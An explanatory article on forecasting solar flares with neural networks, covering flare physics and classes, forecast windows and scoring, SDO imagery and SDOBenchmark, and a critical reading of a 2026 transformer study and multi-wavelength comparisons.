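# Forecasting solar flares with a transformer model from multi-wavelength images of the Sun

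## What a solar flare forecast predicts

A solar flare is a sudden release of magnetic energy on the Sun, which reaches Earth as a burst of radiation. Strong flares can black out short-wave radio within minutes, and weather services in several countries publish daily flare forecasts. Researchers also train neural networks to forecast flares from satellite images. A press report from Ukraine, 24 Канал's *Дослідники нарешті навчилися прогнозувати сонячні спалахи* (2026), describes one such network, developed by researchers at the University of Jordan and University College London. The network uses images of sunspot regions in ten channels to forecast whether a strong flare will follow within 24 hours.

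### How an active region stores and releases energy

Most large flares start in active regions, areas of strong magnetic field that often contain sunspots. The field leaves the Sun's surface at spots of one polarity, arches through the corona (the thin, hot outer atmosphere) and returns at spots of the opposite polarity. Left alone, the arches would settle into the shape with the least energy, which physicists call the potential field. They rarely get the chance. Sunspots drift, turn and slide past one another, and the arches rooted in them stretch and twist. The energy above the minimum is the free energy, and Toriumi (2024), in *Solar Sources of Flares and CMEs*, writes it as

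$$\Delta E = \int \frac{B^2}{8\pi}\,dV - \int \frac{B_{pot}^2}{8\pi}\,dV$$

where B is the strength of the actual field, B_pot that of the potential field, and the integrals run over the volume of the corona above the region. Only this surplus can power a flare. A region with a very strong field and no surplus has nothing to release.

The surplus energy tends to collect above the line where the two polarities meet. In flare-productive regions, the field there runs almost along the line instead of straight across it. Rempel and Chintzoglou (2026) simulated such a build-up in *Data-inspired simulation of AR 11158*. They moved four sunspots along the paths that the spots of a real active region had followed in February 2011, but at twice the speed. The free energy began to rise after about ten hours, when two spots of opposite polarity started to slide past each other. About four hours later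 it exceeded 4 × 10²⁵ joules, and a single flare of the strongest class released about half of that. Ten weaker flares followed. They deliberately left out the new magnetic field that keeps rising from below in a real region, so the simulation tests one mechanism and does not reproduce the events of 2011. The result agrees with Toriumi's general point that one flare uses up only part of the stored energy, which is why a region that has just flared may well flare again.

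The release happens through magnetic reconnection, in which field lines that point in different directions come together, break, and rejoin in a less strained arrangement. The energy this frees heats gas to millions of degrees, accelerates particles and sometimes throws material off the Sun. Chitta, Pontin and colleagues (2025), in *A magnetic avalanche as the central engine powering a solar flare*, studied a strong flare on 30 September 2024 that the Solar Orbiter spacecraft photographed every two seconds. About half an hour before the flare, small reconnection events were flickering where loops of magnetic field crossed. They grew more energetic, reached a filament, which is a rope of cooler gas that hangs in the magnetic field, and then spread through all of it in about two minutes. Chitta and colleagues compare the process to an avalanche. They also point out that the surface motions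 that build up energy in the region take minutes, while reconnection takes seconds, so the two are largely decoupled. This is one flare, but if others behave alike, an image from the previous day can show how much energy has built up but gives little indication of the minute the flare will start.

Forecasters therefore look for signs that a region is storing energy. Toriumi names a large area, a complicated magnetic layout and rapid change. Rapid change matters because energy has to build up faster than it drains away. Sunspots in which dark cores of opposite polarity sit inside a single outer ring flare especially often; one such group produced more than 200 flares in March 1989. Rempel and Chintzoglou acknowledge that exactly how complexity leads to flares is still an open question. In practice, most forecasts are based on how often similar-looking regions flared in the past.

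### The flare classes

A solar flare's class depends on its peak flux of soft X-rays, which the American GOES weather satellites measure at wavelengths from 0.1 to 0.8 nanometres. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, uses a scale of five letters, each starting at ten times the flux of the one before (Space Weather Prediction Center, *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)*).

| Class | Peak X-ray flux at Earth, watts per square metre | Weakest flare in the class, relative to M1.0 |
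|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1/1000 |
| B | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1/100 |
| C | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1/10 |
| M | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 |
| X | 0.0001 and above | 10 |

The number after the letter multiplies the class's starting value, so an M5.2 flare is 5.2 times as strong as an M1.0. The X class has no upper limit. According to *Magnetic Evolution of Highly-Sheared Region in Active Region 13842* (2026), the largest flare so far in the current solar cycle, the Sun's roughly 11-year swing in activity, was an X9.0 on 3 October 2024. An X9.0 flare has a peak flux of 0.0009 watts per square metre.

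The class letters divide a continuous scale at round numbers, so an M9.9 flare is within about one per cent of an X1.0 but has almost ten times the peak of an M1.0. A forecast of "M-class or stronger" counts a C9.9 flare as a quiet day and an M1.0 as an event, although instruments on Earth would detect little difference between their effects. The class also records only the peak in one band of X-rays. *The NWRA Classification Infrastructure* (2018), which describes an American forecasting system, acknowledges that this is a limited measure of the energy a flare gives off.

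### Flares, coronal mass ejections and particle storms

News reports often use "solar storm" for both flares and other solar eruptions. A flare is a burst of light that takes about eight minutes to reach Earth. Its effects begin as soon as it becomes visible here, so seeing the flare gives no advance warning.

A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of magnetised gas that can weigh billions of tons. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections* lists speeds from below 250 to nearly 3,000 kilometres per second. The fastest clouds take 15 to 18 hours to reach Earth, and slow ones take several days. If one hits Earth, it can cause a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field.

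In a particle storm, charged particles, mainly protons, reach Earth after an eruption has accelerated them to a large fraction of the speed of light. The first can arrive about ten minutes after the eruption, and others many hours later. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Radiation Storm* defines the official start as the time when the flux of protons with energies of at least 10 million electronvolts reaches ten per square centimetre per second per steradian. The storm can last for days.

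Sometimes one eruption produces a flare, a coronal mass ejection and a particle storm. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) recorded an X-class flare at 18:09 UTC on 18 January 2026 and the arrival of a coronal mass ejection 25 hours later. The accompanying particle storm reached the second-highest of five levels, which was last recorded in October 2003 (NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, *S4 (Severe) Solar Radiation Storm in Progress, January 19th, 2026*, 2026).

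Two weeks later a single active region produced a run of strong flares but few ejections directed at Earth. SIDC's *X-class flares and a geomagnetic storm* (2026), a log kept by forecasters at the Royal Observatory of Belgium, covers an X8.1 flare late on 1 February, one of the strongest of the cycle. No particle storm followed, and the ejected cloud only brushed Earth's magnetic field, causing a minor geomagnetic storm. For an X1.0 flare earlier the same day, the forecasters found no ejection in the images they had by that evening. Over the following week Rodriguez (2026), in *Space Weather Briefing*, counted 6 X-class and 49 M-class flares but only one ejection directed at Earth. Even a flare forecast that was right every day that week would have been almost no use to a power company trying to anticipate geomagnetic storms.

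### What the forecast states

"A strong flare is likely tomorrow" is too vague a forecast to check. Operational forecasters have settled on a shorthand that specifies most of the missing details. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II. Benchmarks, Metrics and Performance Results* (2019) uses the form M1.0+/0/24 throughout. M1.0+ is the threshold, meaning a flare of M1.0 or stronger. The 0 is the latency, the number of hours between issuing the forecast and the start of the forecast window, and the 24 is the length of that window in hours. A forecast issued at midnight for a window that starts the following midnight would have a latency of 24.

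An X2 flare fulfils a forecast of "M1.0+" (M1.0 or stronger) but not a forecast of "an M-class flare", which covers only M1.0 to M9.9. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. III. Systematic Behaviors* (2019) lists systems that make each kind of forecast.

The shorthand leaves out the place. A forecast may concern one active region or the whole visible disk of the Sun. The UK's Met Office does both, as *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017) explains: four times a day it gives every active region a percentage for M-class and for X-class flares over the next 24 hours, and then one for the full disk. The regional figures come from the past record of sunspot groups of the same type. If such groups averaged μ flares a day, and flares arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one flare in a day is 1 − e^(−μ). Half a flare a day gives 39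 per cent. For the disk, forecasters combine the regions:

$$P_{disk} = 1 - (1-P_1)(1-P_2)(1-P_3)\cdots$$

Three regions with flare probabilities of 39, 10 and 5 per cent therefore give a probability of 48 per cent for the whole Sun. The formula treats the regions as independent, and *The NWRA Classification Infrastructure* warns that this assumption may fail at busy times, when magnetic fields link many regions on the disk. Whether or not the regions are independent, the full-disk probability is at least as high as that of the region most likely to flare. Good results on single-region forecasts don't show that a model can forecast well for the full disk, or the reverse.

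Forecasters can publish the probability itself or use a threshold to turn it into a yes or a no, a step that *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. IV. Evaluating Consecutive-Day Forecasting Patterns* (2020) describes for operational systems. The 48 per cent above becomes a no with a threshold of 50 per cent and a yes with a threshold of 30 per cent. The lower threshold catches more flares but raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on which error harms the user more.

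One day's outcome cannot show that a probability forecast was wrong. In early February 2026, NOAA (2026) put the chance of a particle storm at 30 per cent for each of three consecutive days, and none came. If the days were independent and the forecasts correct, that would happen about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.34). Only a long series of forecasts can show whether such probabilities are accurate.

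### Forecast window and lead time

Suppose a forecast issued at midnight predicts a flare within the next 24 hours. Users have 23 hours to prepare if the flare comes at 23:00, but only ten minutes if it comes at 00:10. The forecast counts as equally correct in both cases. The time between the forecast and the flare is called the lead time, and a 24-hour window sets only its upper limit. If flares were spread evenly over the window, the average lead time would be 12 hours.

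It is easy to confuse a forecast window with a lead time. The 24 Канал report describes a window, but its web page title, which translates as "AI forecasts solar flares 24 hours ahead", suggests a lead time.

Real lead times are shorter still, because images need processing. *The NWRA Classification Infrastructure* allows 2.2 hours between observation and the issue of a forecast. Studies on archived data usually ignore this delay. In the flare forecasting benchmark from *SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), the forecast window opens at the time of the image. Predicting a flare that occurs ten minutes after the image therefore counts as a success, though in daily use the flare would be over before anyone had read the forecast.

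A forecast also needs a rule for which flares count at the edges of its window. Roy and colleagues assign a flare to a window by its start time, while a widely used collection by Boucheron and colleagues uses its peak time. The X1.0 flare of 1 February 2026 started at 12:25 UTC and peaked at 12:33. The Belgian forecasters issue their daily forecast at 12:30, so that flare falls before the new window by start time and inside it by peak time. If a region erupts only in the twenty-fifth hour, a yes forecast counts as a false alarm. 24 Канал reports that some of the Jordan and London model's false alarms were for regions in a state of "readiness" that did not erupt within the 24 hours.

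### The satellite, and how a network learns from it

Most flare-forecasting models use images from the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), a NASA satellite launched on 11 February 2010 that sends down about 1.5 terabytes of data a day. One of its two imaging instruments photographs the solar atmosphere in ultraviolet light. The other measures the magnetic field at the Sun's surface and produces magnetograms, which are maps of the field's strength and direction. SDO orbits Earth and can image only the side of the Sun that faces Earth, so there is little earlier data on a region that has just rotated into view.

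A neural network is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, often millions, that turns an image into a probability. In training, a program feeds it an image, compares its output with the GOES record of flares over the next 24 hours, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a great many images. For example, *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (Riggi, Romano and colleagues, 2025) used 759,357 magnetograms for training, 95,933 for validation (comparing versions of a model and choosing settings), and 94,757 for the final test. Of the test images, 3,312 preceded an M-class or X-class flare.

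A network with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training images, so it must be tested on images that are new to it. This is difficult with the Sun because many images of the same active region are nearly identical. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem using the Boucheron collection, whose 950,047 magnetograms show just 1,570 active regions, or about 600 images of each. If a researcher splits these images at random, almost every test image has a near-duplicate in the training set, and the score comes out far too high. The collection therefore keeps all images of a region in the same set.

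Other researchers split the data by date. The Sun rotates about once every 27 days and brings long-lived magnetic patterns back into view, so Roy and colleagues advise a gap of at least half a rotation between training and test data. They also advise sampling the whole solar cycle, since a network trained only on active years may forecast poorly in quiet ones. Their core image collection uses 2010 to 2018 for training, 2019 for validation and 2020 for testing, but 2019 and 2020 were both close to the minimum of the cycle, when strong flares are scarce.

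## What the July 2026 study did and reported

The American Geophysical Union published the study, and 24 Канал described it in an article of 4 July 2026. This account is based on that article, not on the paper. The two researchers' names, transliterated from the article's Ukrainian, are Duniia Alatum, of the artificial intelligence department at the University of Jordan, and Nikos Nikolau, of University College London.

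Alatum and Nikolau's network takes one active region at a time, as a short sequence of images from the last hours before the forecast. The images come in ten channels that include extreme ultraviolet light and magnetograms. They chose this short sequence over a long record of the region's past. The core of the network is a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, while lighter layers pick out local patterns. The researchers tested the network on SDOBenchmark, a public collection of SDO images from January 2012 to December 2017.

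### The reported results

According to 24 Канал, the network recognised the vast majority of potentially dangerous regions and had a lower false alarm rate than earlier methods. Alatum makes a milder claim in the article. She says the approach can reliably identify regions likely to produce strong flares within 24 hours while keeping false alarms at an acceptable level, which does not imply that it outperforms other methods.

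The researchers also found that changes in the magnetic field during the few hours before a flare provide critical information for a short-term forecast. They had designed the network to detect such changes by subtracting images in the sequence from one another. The finding fits the physics of how regions store energy. Training the same network with and without the changes would test directly whether they matter, but 24 Канал mentions no such comparison.

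Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting solar flares with machine learning*, ran a closely related test. They used 20 magnetic measurements of each region, taken every 12 minutes for 48 hours. They gave one simple linear model the whole series and another only the 48-hour averages. The model with the whole series forecast better, both for flares of at least C class and for flares of at least M class. A region's recent history therefore seems to hold information that its average state lacks, but the test does not show whether that information comes from the last few hours.

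### The reported failures and the planned extension

The model raised false alarms for regions that looked ready to erupt. 24 Канал gives the example of large, complicated sunspot groups that show signs of activity but then produce only C-class flares. The problem is partly due to the scoring, in which any flare below M1.0, even a C9.9, counts as quiet.

Alatum and Nikolau regard these cases as a physical limit on forecasting. This is plausible, but almost any false alarm can be described afterwards as a region that was ready to flare and happened not to. If the regions really were on the verge of erupting, they should flare more often the following day than regions the network had classed as quiet. If they don't, the alarms were ordinary mistakes. The article doesn't report how often they flared the following day. It also gives no examples of missed flares, although "the vast majority" implies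 that there were some, and for many users a missed flare is the more serious error.

The researchers plan to adapt the model to the full solar disk so that forecasters can use it in daily operations. This is difficult because a full-disk forecast must also cover flares near the edges of the disk, where the Sun's curvature distorts the view. Studies of single regions often leave these edges out. Wang and colleagues kept only regions within 68 degrees of the central meridian. *JW-FD_V2*, a collection of magnetograms for flare forecasting (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses a limit of 60 degrees, which excludes a third of the visible longitudes.

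Daily forecasts also have to use whatever data arrive that day. Researchers have trained flare models on both operational data and the more carefully prepared science-quality data, usually with little processing. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Flare Prediction using Machine Learning Models*, warn that forecasts can get worse when modellers ignore defects in these sources or inconsistencies between them. A model that does well on archived images may therefore do worse on a live feed.

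### What the article omits

The article does not give skill scores, the exact flare threshold or the names of the earlier methods, and each omission limits what a reader can conclude.

The claim of fewer false alarms means little without the share of flares caught, because a network can always reduce its false alarms by issuing fewer warnings. Wang and colleagues compared their network with an earlier one, Deep Flare Net, for flares of at least M class. Their network raised a false alarm in 6.2 per cent of quiet cases, against 12.8 per cent for Deep Flare Net, but it caught only 68.5 per cent of the flares, against 89.1 per cent.

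"A low rate of false alarms" is ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of quiet cases that set off an alarm. *Toward Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods* (2012) uses the same abbreviation, FAR, for the share of alarms that are false. The network that raised a false alarm in 6.2 per cent of quiet cases was wrong in about 69 per cent of its alarms, because quiet cases vastly outnumber flares.

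Four counts would clear this up: flares correctly forecast, flares missed, false alarms, and quiet cases correctly forecast as quiet. A reader can calculate all the usual scores from these counts. *Toward Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods* noted in 2012 that most flare forecasting studies did not publish them.

The missing threshold matters because flares quickly become rarer as their class rises. During the solar cycle that ended in 2008, about 4 per cent of active regions typically produced an M-class flare within a day and only 0.4 per cent an X-class flare, according to the same work. The article calls M-class and X-class flares the most dangerous and counts a region with only C-class flares as a failure, so the threshold was probably M1.0, but it could have been higher. A score for flares of M1.0 and above would not show how well the model forecasts X-class flares.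 *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016) tested several methods on common data and found that they generally did better on weaker flares.

Some methods in that comparison scored much lower than their previously published results suggested, which is also a reason to ask which earlier methods the new network beat, and on what data. If Alatum and Nikolau retrained the older methods on SDOBenchmark and tested them on the same samples, the new network's comparison with them is fair. If they took the older scores from other papers, the difference could come from the data rather than the network.

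### SDOBenchmark

The research group i4Ds built the collection for people who know machine learning but not solar physics. Its web page, *SDOBenchmark*, lists 8,336 training samples and 886 test samples. A complete sample has 40 images of one active region, ten at each of four time steps, but many samples are incomplete. At each step, eight images come from the instrument that photographs the solar atmosphere and two from the one that measures the magnetic field. Every image is a JPEG of 256 by 256 pixels. A missing image is a problem for a network that uses differences between time steps, because it can spoil the comparisons with both the previous step and the next.

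Each sample in SDOBenchmark is labelled with the peak X-ray flux within the next 24 hours, which ranges from 0.000000001 watts per square metre for a quiet Sun to 0.001 for the largest flare in a decade. Turning this into a yes-or-no forecast requires a cut-off, and studies that use the dataset may choose different ones.

The collection is tiny by the standards of the field. JW-FD, for comparison, has 2,003,969 magnetograms of 3,083 active regions, about 650 per region. i4Ds deliberately kept the number of images low so that a network could not memorise individual regions. It selected only a few images of each region, as different from one another as possible, and kept the regions in the test set out of the training set.

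Researchers can enlarge a small training set by adding altered copies of its images, but i4Ds advises against nearly all such alterations. Mirroring an image left to right, for instance, makes the Sun appear to rotate backwards. i4Ds allows only flipping images upside down, which can at most double the data.

The page lists two early results, both by Roman Bolzern. One is a fixed baseline that assigns the same flux to every sample, so its true skill statistic (TSS) is 0. The TSS is the share of flares caught minus the share of quiet cases that raised a false alarm. The other result, "First competitive model", has a TSS of 0.45. A model could get that score by catching 65 per cent of flares with false alarms in 20 per cent of quiet cases, or by catching 50 per cent of flares with false alarms in 5 per cent.

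The useless fixed baseline beats the model on i4Ds's official measure, the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual flux. The error is 0.0000153 for the baseline and 0.000036 for the model. To see how this can happen, suppose 99 of 100 regions stay quiet and one produces an X1.0 flare. A rule that always predicts quiet is wrong once, by 0.0001, so its average error is 0.000001. A model that predicts the X1.0 flare perfectly but also predicts an M2.0 flare for ten quiet regions has an average error of 0.000002. Most forecasters would much prefer the model. i4Ds argues that the mean absolute error gives strong flares enough weight, but its table of results suggests otherwise.

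The TSS of 0.45 is a low bar for a network from 2026. The SDOBenchmark repository dates from February 2018 and was last updated in April 2020, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects. i4Ds wrote on the page that nobody yet knew how well models could do on the data. Beating 0.45 would show little more than that a network is better than a first attempt.

### What a test set of this size and period can show

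What limits the test is the number of strong flares in it, which is far smaller than 886. Wang and colleagues counted the active regions and flares in their data for each year:

| Year | Active regions | M-class flares | X-class flares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 168 | 124 | 7 |
| 2013 | 183 | 97 | 12 |
| 2014 | 194 | 194 | 16 |
| 2015 | 143 | 128 | 2 |
| 2016 | 109 | 15 | 0 |
| 2017 | 52 | 37 | 4 |

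That makes 595 M-class and 41 X-class flares in six years. The test set holds about a tenth of the SDOBenchmark samples. If it also holds about a tenth of the flares, it has about 57 M-class and 4 X-class flares. The real numbers may well differ, because i4Ds selected the samples and one 24-hour window can contain several flares, but they are unlikely to be in the hundreds.

The uncertainty of a TSS follows from these counts. If a network catches a share p of the flares and raises false alarms in a share q of the quiet cases, the standard error is approximately

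$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_f} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n_q}}$$

where n_f is the number of flare samples and n_q the number of quiet ones. Take a network that catches 80 per cent of 60 flares and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of 826 quiet cases. Its TSS is 0.70 and the standard error is 0.05, nearly all of it from the flares. The network's true skill could easily be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. *The NWRA Classification Infrastructure* has similar figures from real forecasts: an uncertainty of 0.06 to 0.10 with 40 flare events, and 0.01 with 2,636.

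The formula treats every sample as independent, but samples from the same region are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. When two networks are tested on the same samples, the difference between their scores is usually less uncertain than either score alone, because both networks get the same easy and hard cases. A test set like this one can separate a good network from a poor one, but two good ones would be hard to tell apart. It can show almost nothing about X-class flares, since a network that catches only half of them still has a 6 per cent chance of catching four out of four.

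The mix of samples also affects the proportion of false alarms. *Toward Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods* discusses a study of only 55 active regions, of which 31 per cent produced M-class flares, compared with the usual 4 per cent. For the network in the example above, three out of four alarms would be false at 4 per cent, but only about one in five at 31 per cent. i4Ds picked its samples for variety, so the proportion of false alarms on SDOBenchmark may not match what a forecaster would see on the real Sun.

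The choice of years may also affect the scores. The period from 2012 to 2017 covers the peak of one fairly weak solar cycle and most of its decline, and more than nine-tenths of the M-class flares came in the first four years. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the same type of network on 2011 to 2014 and then on 2015 to 2018, keeping the proportion of flares equal. Scores for flares of at least C class were clearly better in the later years, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. They found no clear difference for flares of at least M class, though the later period had few such flares. Goodwin, Sadykov and Martens (2024), in *Investigating Performance Trends of Simulated Real-time Solar Flare Predictions*, simulated daily forecasting with three simpler types of model and found that the false alarm rate tended to rise with the Sun's background X-ray level, which is higher when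 the Sun is active.

The Sun has since been much more active than it was at the end of the SDOBenchmark period. One week in February 2026 had 49 M-class and 6 X-class flares, more of each than Wang and colleagues counted in all of 2017. A low false alarm rate from 2012 to 2017 may not hold up under such conditions, so the obvious next test is on flares from after 2017. That test would also have to account for the ageing of SDO's detectors. i4Ds notes that several have lost sensitivity, which makes their images progressively darker. A network trained on the older, brighter images could respond to the fading as if the Sun had changed.

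## What each wavelength shows and whether more of them help

The gas above an active region ranges from a few thousand degrees to more than ten million, and no single image covers that range. As the gas heats up, its iron atoms lose more electrons, and the wavelengths they emit depend on how many they have lost. Iron that has lost eight electrons emits at 171 ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre) and is common only around 650,000 kelvin, so a camera with a filter for that wavelength records almost only gas near that temperature. A loop of gas that heats to two million kelvin fades at 171 Å and brightens at 211 Å. If more gas flows into the loop, it can brighten at all the observed wavelengths together. Kniezewski, Mason and colleagues (2024) explain in *131 and 304 Å Emission Variability Increases Hours Prior to Solar Flare* that this is because most extreme-ultraviolet brightness depends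 on the square of the density.

SDO has nine ultraviolet channels, seven of them in the extreme ultraviolet. Most of the temperatures below come from *A Machine Learning Dataset Prepared From the NASA Solar Dynamics Observatory Mission* (Galvez, Fouhey and colleagues, 2019). Its value for 304 Å, about two million kelvin, seems to have been swapped with another line's, so the table uses the 304 Å value from *SDO/AIA Observations of a Reflecting Longitudinal Wave in a Coronal Loop* (2014). The layers, from the bottom up, are the photosphere (the visible surface), the chromosphere, the thin transition region, where the temperature climbs steeply, and the corona.

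| Channel | Main source of the light | Temperature, million kelvin | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 Å | Iron | 6.5 | Hot corona, flares |
| 131 Å | Iron | 0.4 and about 10 | Transition region; flares |
| 171 Å | Iron | 0.65 | Transition region, lower corona |
| 193 Å | Iron | 1.35 | Corona |
| 211 Å | Iron | 1.9 | Corona of active regions |
| 304 Å | Helium | 0.05 | Upper chromosphere |
| 335 Å | Iron | 2.7 | Corona of active regions |
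| 1600 Å | Broad band | No single value | Lower chromosphere |
| 1700 Å | Broad band | No single value | Photosphere |
| Magnetogram | Visible light | Maps the field instead | Photosphere |
| Visible-light image | Visible light | No single value | Photosphere, with its sunspots |

The 131 Å channel is ambiguous because both fairly cool gas and gas at flare temperatures are bright in it. Kniezewski and colleagues tell them apart by eye, since the hot gas looks fuzzy and the cool gas looks compact. A network has to learn the difference from examples or from the other channels.

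The ten channels in SDOBenchmark are everything in the table except 1600 Å.

### The argument for combining them

Magnetograms show where a region stores energy, and images of the atmosphere above it show gas heating up and loops rearranging. A network trained on both should therefore forecast better than one trained on either alone. This argument is reasonable, but each part needs checking.

There is strong evidence that magnetograms are useful. In *Flare Prediction Using Photospheric and Coronal Image Data*, Jonas, Bobra and colleagues (2017) compared 25 magnetic measurements and found that total current helicity, which indicates twisted fields, was the best predictor. But magnetograms cover only the surface, while the free energy is in the corona. Nobody can measure the coronal field directly, so researchers estimate it with models that rest on assumptions. Stored energy may also not be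 enough to start a flare, according to a conference abstract by Krista, a solar physicist at the University of Colorado, who describes the start of flares as one of the most debated subjects in solar physics.

Jonas and colleagues argue that the coronal field changes visibly during a flare, while changes in the surface field are near the limit of what instruments can detect. This is weak support for forecasting from images of the atmosphere, because a forecast needs signs that appear hours before the flare. In *Properties of Flare-Imminent versus Flare-Quiet Active Regions* (2022), Leka and colleagues looked for such signs and found that regions about to flare tend to have small, short-lived brightenings, and that 94 Å was the most informative channel. A region's total brightness was also a good predictor, but its average brightness was not. Larger regions have higher totals, and a magnetogram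 already shows a region's size, so some of the forecasting skill of ultraviolet images comes from information the magnetogram already provides.

### Testing one channel at a time

*Toward Reliable Solar Flare Forecasting* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of the ten SDOBenchmark channels. It tested each channel separately with three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to find local patterns. When distinguishing regions with an M-class or X-class flare from quiet ones, the best network had a TSS of 0.86 with magnetograms, 0.83 with 94 Å, 0.82 with 1700 Å, 0.75 with 304 Å and 0.73 with 171 Å.

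With only the visible-light image, the model scored 0.82, nearly as well as with the magnetogram. The visible-light image is an ordinary photograph of sunspots, with no direct information about the magnetic field or the corona. The small difference suggests that much of the skill on this task comes from recognising large, complicated sunspot groups, which forecasters have done by eye for decades.

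The task was also easy, because the comparison left out every region whose strongest flare was C-class, and those regions caused false alarms for the Jordan and London network. When the networks had to separate M-class from C-class regions, the best scores fell to about 0.58, with 94 Å and the magnetogram nearly level. Even these scores should be treated with some caution, because they match those for a different task, separating C-class regions from quiet ones, to within 0.012 for all thirty pairs of network and channel. There is no obvious reason for two different tasks to agree so closely, and one set of results may be a rerun of the other.

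*Toward Reliable Solar Flare Forecasting* describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the test data were probably also used to pick the best of 50 training rounds. That would make all the scores somewhat too high.

It also reports that the SDOBenchmark test set has 176 samples with a strong flare (at least M1.0), about three times as many as an even share of the period's flares would give. Strong flares follow 20 per cent of the test samples but only 6 per cent of the training samples. With 176 of these samples instead of the estimated 60 or so, the standard error of the TSS falls from 0.05 to about 0.03 for the example network that catches 80 per cent of flares. The true uncertainty is higher because the test set comes from just 91 active regions. The gap between the magnetogram and 94 Å could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the magnetogram and 171 Å probably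 isn't.

Francisco, Guastavino and colleagues (2024) obtained a different ranking in *Multimodal Flare Forecasting with Deep Learning*. They forecast flares of at least M class within 24 hours for the full disk, using images at two-hour intervals from May 2010 to April 2023. They developed the networks on data up to 2019 and kept the later years for a final test. The 94 Å channel came first and 304 Å second, both ahead of the magnetogram. In the final test, 94 Å scored 3.4 per cent higher than the magnetogram on the TSS and 12 per cent higher on the Heidke skill score (HSS), which measures the improvement in correct forecasts over chance and depends on how common flares are.

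The results may disagree for several reasons. A full-disk forecast includes regions near the edge of the Sun, where magnetograms are distorted but coronal loops are still easy to see. Francisco and colleagues also corrected their images for the ageing of the instrument, which has affected 304 Å especially badly. The SDOBenchmark images get darker over the years, which may be why 304 Å did so poorly there. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy.

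Both studies rank 94 Å as the most useful channel or close to it. This channel records gas at more than six million kelvin, so it may partly show that a region is already active. In line with this, Francisco and colleagues found that their networks had almost no skill when activity changed from one day to the next.

### Testing combinations

Jonas and colleagues were the first to try forecasting flares from magnetic maps combined with images of several layers of the Sun's atmosphere. Their data included about five million images of 2,182 active regions from 2010 to 2014. The model's inputs were the magnetic data, images at 1600, 171 and 193 Å, and each region's flare history. They repeated the experiment on at least 90 different splits of the data to see how much the results depended on the choice of test regions. In each split, no region appeared in both the training and test sets.

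Jonas and colleagues' model had a TSS of 0.81 ± 0.03 for flares of at least M class within 24 hours. The best TSS came from the magnetic data and the flare record, without the ultraviolet images. The images helped only on a second measure, which combines the share of flares predicted with the share of alarms that were correct. Results on both measures varied so much between data splits that the team could make only broad comparisons. Their model was also linear and didn't use the 94 Å channel, which later studies found to be the best ultraviolet channel. The result is therefore weak evidence against ultraviolet images in general.

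In a stronger test, Francisco and colleagues trained separate networks on magnetograms, 304 Å images and 94 Å images, then combined the extracted features in a final layer. The HSS was 5.7 per cent higher than for 94 Å alone in the final test and 7.4 per cent higher in the earlier years, while the TSS improved less. A single network given all three images from the start did no better than one given 94 Å alone. They suggest that the first layer of such a network adds the channels together, which works for similar images but not for a magnetic map and a picture of hot gas. How a network combines its channels can therefore matter as much as which channels it has, and attention is another way to combine them.

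Another network combined three coronal channels, 94, 193 and 211 Å, without a magnetogram. Its HSS was 0.46, 18 per cent higher than with the magnetogram alone. The absolute gain is modest, since the magnetogram's score works out at about 0.39. The combination that included a magnetogram did not clearly beat the coronal network. Extra wavelengths did help here, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that a forecast needs data on both the surface magnetic field and the atmosphere above it.

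*Advancing Solar Flare Forecasting with a Deep Learning Approach Using Multimodal Inputs* (Doria Rosales, Lepreti and Primavera, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Its network uses 36-minute sequences of magnetograms, visible-light images, and 193 and 304 Å images, plus two magnetic measurements of the region, to forecast flares of at least C5.0 within two hours. It predicted 97.6 per cent of flares, had a TSS of 0.86 and significantly outperformed networks with a single type of input.

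A TSS of 0.86 with 97.6 per cent of flares caught means that the network raised false alarms in about 12 per cent of quiet cases. Given these figures, its overall accuracy of 92.7 per cent implies that just under half of the test cases were flares. On the real Sun, a given region rarely produces a C5.0 flare in the next two hours. If it happened in one case out of a hundred, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false. The full set of inputs may still have a real advantage over single inputs, but comparing single inputs with the full set does not show which added inputs were responsible. Forecasting flares over the next two hours is also a different problem from forecasting them for the next day.

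### The disputed result for 94 Å

Published accounts of one study conflict on whether combining wavelengths improves forecasts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning–based Solar Flare Forecasting Model. III. Extracting Precursors from EUV Images*, trained convolutional networks on six extreme-ultraviolet channels. Riggi and colleagues report that the study obtained a TSS of 0.92 with 94 Å alone and about 0.75 with a combination of wavelengths. Francisco and colleagues report that averaging the forecasts of the single-wavelength networks gave better results than any one of those networks.

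Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different experiments. Averaging the outputs of six separate networks tends to cancel their individual errors. Feeding six images into one network makes training harder. Francisco and colleagues saw no improvement when they combined three dissimilar inputs, but they also saw no drop as large as the one from 0.92 to 0.75. In principle, a network that receives all six channels can learn to ignore five of them, so a loss of 0.17 would have to come from the training or the test data, not from the extra wavelengths.

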